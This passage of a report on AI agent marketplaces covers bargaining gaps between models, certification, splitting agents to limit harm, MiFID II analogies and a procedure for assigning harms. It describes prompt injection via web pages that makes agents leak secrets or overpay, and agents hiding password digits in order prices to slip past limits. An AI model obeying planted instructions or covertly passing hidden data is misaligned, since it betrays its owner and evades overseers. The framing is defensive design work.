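An operator could remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together, as in a batch auction. The order should be random, because position also affects some models' choices. Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical restaurants 57.1% of the time. The operator could also check awards before displaying them. Bansal and colleagues did not test these remedies, but some evidence suggests that small changes to the rules can help. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents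 that placed group food orders for several users. Blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than running them again did.

### Owners with weaker agents

An agent can also harm its owner just by being worse at bargaining than the agent on the other side. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated on Slack, a workplace messaging system, without human involvement.

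The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. After the experiment, people exchanged the goods from one of the Opus-only runs, in which agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, owners with Opus completed about two more deals each. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. In an extreme case, a broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

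Owners didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, suggests that people could not see the deal they might have got. That can't be the whole explanation, because the survey showed participants their results from all four runs. An owner in a real market would see only one result and would be even less likely to notice. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

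Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices set by owners who gave this instruction. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) supports this result. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it. The researchers reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

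The computing-time market can avoid most of this problem by selling standard hours in an auction where everyone pays the same price. An agent then can't lose money by haggling badly, although it still has to bid sensibly. This wouldn't work for a broken bike, because there is only one and its price depends on what two parties agree on.

Better rules would have done less for the participants in Project Swap. Each participant talked to Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their owners, rather than because they traded badly. Even a platform that ensures fair prices for books must rely on owners to tell their agents which books they want.

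### Minimum standards for every agent

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence, the second of which sets minimum standards for each agent. Some concern the agent's surroundings. It must run in its own restricted environment, and authorised people must be able to stop it, along with any work it has passed to other agents. Others concern the model, which should follow its owner's intentions and resist manipulation. Agents that pass robustness tests would receive certificates, and inspectors would retest them as the benchmarks improved.

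One objection to setting requirements for each agent is that it brings back the problem protocol guarantees were meant to avoid. Inspectors test an agent in one environment, but its behaviour changes with the agents around it. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which language-model agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. Whole groups sometimes came to favour one name heavily, although none of their members did so when tested alone, so inspecting every agent individually would have missed the group's preference.

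The objection applies to some certificates, but not to those that hold regardless of what the model chooses to do. If software outside the model can end an agent's process, the agent will stop no matter what messages it has received or who sent them. A certificate that an agent has no tool for running programs also holds whatever other agents it interacts with. Franco and Gershenson's receiver, which ran a dangerous program when it got a 7, could never have obtained that certificate. The drawback is that these certificates also rule out useful behaviour, such as running a harmless program.

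A certificate of resistance to manipulation is much weaker. It shows only how an agent did against the attacks that testers tried, and a determined attacker will try others. It can still be worth having if the rules limit the damage when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose 2% of the 200 agents in the computing-time market fall to attackers each month, and each can lose at most its $1,000 balance. The owners then lose up to $4,000 a month on average. If a certification standard reduces the rate to 0.5%, this falls to $1,000. But if all 200 agents share a weakness that the tests missed, the owners can lose up to $200,000 even if every agent is certified.

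Safe agents may also lose business. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks take time and computing power, so careless agents can undercut careful ones. They hope buyers will pay more for certified agents and want insurers to charge riskier agents higher premiums. The preference for first offers puts careful agents at a further disadvantage, because an agent that spends ten seconds checking its work may lose the sale to one that doesn't. Collecting offers until a deadline would also protect agents that take time to be careful.

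### Limiting what one agent can know and do

An owner can also limit the harm an agent can do, so that less depends on whether it behaves well. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) argue for building systems from agents that have restricted information, computing power, authority and tools, and that communicate only through explicit interfaces. Their main example is the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out. An agent with all three can leak its owner's secrets if someone plants the right instructions in a web page. If no single agent has all three, a secret has to cross an interface between agents before it can leak, and software can check or block it there.

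A typical buying agent in the computing-time market has all three, because it knows its owner's budget, reads sellers' descriptions and sends messages. The owner could divide the work among three agents:

- One knows the budget and sets a maximum price for each hour.
- One reads sellers' descriptions and can output only a machine type, a time and a price.
- One receives those fields and the maximum price, and places the order.

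A malicious description can still make the second agent report a false machine type, but that agent doesn't know the budget and can't place an order.

Reid and colleagues give an example of how such interfaces also catch honest mistakes. An employee asks a company's chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent. If the chatbot sends a plain sentence, the booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket departing from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, it leaves the departure airport and cabin class blank, so the booking agent asks for them.

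Hyland and colleagues accept that limits on each agent don't automatically make the whole system safe. Even if the agents satisfy local properties *P*₁ to *Pₙ*, the system may not satisfy a global property *G*. Agents may get around their separate limits by delegating to one another, or hide information in a permitted field. For example, an order for $40.17 can carry two digits of a password in the cents, so 11 orders a minute can carry 22 digits. Requiring whole-dollar prices would reduce how much agents could hide this way, but not prevent it.

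They say that splitting a system into parts remains "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee" until someone proves when the guarantees for each part still hold once the parts are combined. Their position paper has no experiments. The tests of CaMeL suggest that the approach can work, but that it prevents some useful tasks from being completed and that text leaks between agents unless someone protects the connections too.

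A platform can't see how a firm has built its agent, so it can't enforce this division of work itself. It can make the division a condition of joining, but the firm has to check it.

### Dividing the duties

Reid and colleagues ask who can apply the controls in each of their three kinds of deployment. A firm that governs every agent can apply them all. In the federated case, a firm relies on the shared framework to deal with conflicting incentives and agents it can't inspect. In open environments, it also relies on public infrastructure and voluntary standards.

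A firm can easily misjudge which case it is in. If it builds an assistant for human customers and one of them sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent that the firm doesn't govern. Controls designed for human customers, who wouldn't be expected to send a thousand questions a minute, may then fail.

European financial law has divided duties in a similar way for years. The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, known as MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Together with its detailed technical rules, it gives both trading firms and venues duties concerning algorithmic trading:

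| Concern | Duty of the trading firm | Duty of the venue |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty orders | Set limits on its own orders and prevent erroneous ones | Reject orders beyond preset price and volume limits |
| Testing | Test algorithms before using them | Provide a place to test, and require firms to certify that they have tested |
| Overload | Have systems with enough capacity | Be able to slow the flow of orders |
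| Emergencies | Be able to cancel all its open orders at once | Be able to halt trading |

The EU amended the directive in 2024, including its provisions on trading halts, so a designer who borrows from it should check the current text.

Two features of these trading rules are useful for agent platforms. The venue and the firm both guard against faulty orders, so one safeguard can fail, as Knight Capital's own limit did, without letting every faulty order through. The firm, rather than the venue, certifies the algorithm because it can see the code, and it must recertify it after a substantial update. An agent platform could similarly require each owner to declare what it tested and to repeat the tests whenever it changes models.

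The comparison is imperfect because EU trading firms usually need a licence and have a regulator that can inspect them, whereas an agent's owner may have neither. The firms' algorithms also do a narrower job than a language model that reads and writes free text. An owner's declaration is therefore weaker evidence in an agent market, unless the owner would lose a deposit if it were false.

### A procedure for assigning harms

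A designer can list the harms that matter and ask these questions about each, in order:

1. Can the platform recognise the harmful action from its form and the record, before it takes effect? If so, refuse it.
2. If not, is one such action tolerable, with the damage growing as agents repeat it? If so, bound its size and frequency.
3. If not, can somebody prove the harm afterwards, and does the owner responsible have money at stake? If so, put a price on it.
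4. If none of these works, watch for the harm, and decide in advance who will intervene and what they may do.

The order matters because later answers depend on more than earlier ones do. Refusals and caps work however agents behave, but prices work only if owners respond to money, and watching works only if somebody notices in time. A designer may still skip a refusal that would block too much useful trade, and many harms need more than one answer. For each rule, the designer should also ask what the agent or its owner must do for it to work. These requirements make up the minimum standards, and the list will probably be shorter than one that starts from everything a good agent ought to do.

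Four harms in the computing-time market show how this works. In the first, an attacker takes over an agent and tries to withdraw its owner's money. The platform can refuse any withdrawal that doesn't go to the bank account the owner registered. But the owner must keep the agent from accessing the login used to change that account, or the attacker would change it before withdrawing the money.

The attacker might instead make the agent buy overpriced hours from an accomplice. These orders look like honest ones, so the platform can't reject them by their form, but it can limit how much the agent spends. With the $50 limit and the token bucket from earlier, the agent can spend at most $850 in two minutes or $400 in 30 seconds. Stopping the agent sooner reduces this spending, so the operator can require each owner to show in a drill that it can stop its agent within 30 seconds. The result of the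 drill doesn't depend on which other agents are in the market. The 30 seconds include the time before anyone notices the problem, so the owner also needs an alert.

A seller may also report hours it never delivered. The platform can catch some of this by sending some machines a job whose answer it already knows. Suppose running a machine costs the seller $6 an hour and the platform checks one hour in five. Under the deterrence condition used against collusion, the seller must lose at least $30 for each fake hour the platform discovers, since a fifth of $30 is $6. The seller's deposit must cover these penalties, and the operator must verify who owns the account so that a seller who forfeits a deposit can't return under another name. Test jobs must also be indistinguishable from real ones.

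The last harm is misleading sales talk. The platform can check claims about awards and past deliveries, but not a hint that a rival is about to raise its prices. It would usually be impossible to prove afterwards that such a hint was a lie, so the operator can only watch for the effects. It could send in test buyers built on both cheap and strong models, and compare what they pay with the best offer available at the time. Owners would have to test their agents against known sales tricks before joining and after every change of model. Baronchelli asks whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anybody with the authority to put it right. Here the operator should have that authority. If test buyers start to overpay, it can turn off free-text messages until it finds out why. Trading can continue in the meantime, because agents need only fixed fields to sell an hour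 of computing time.
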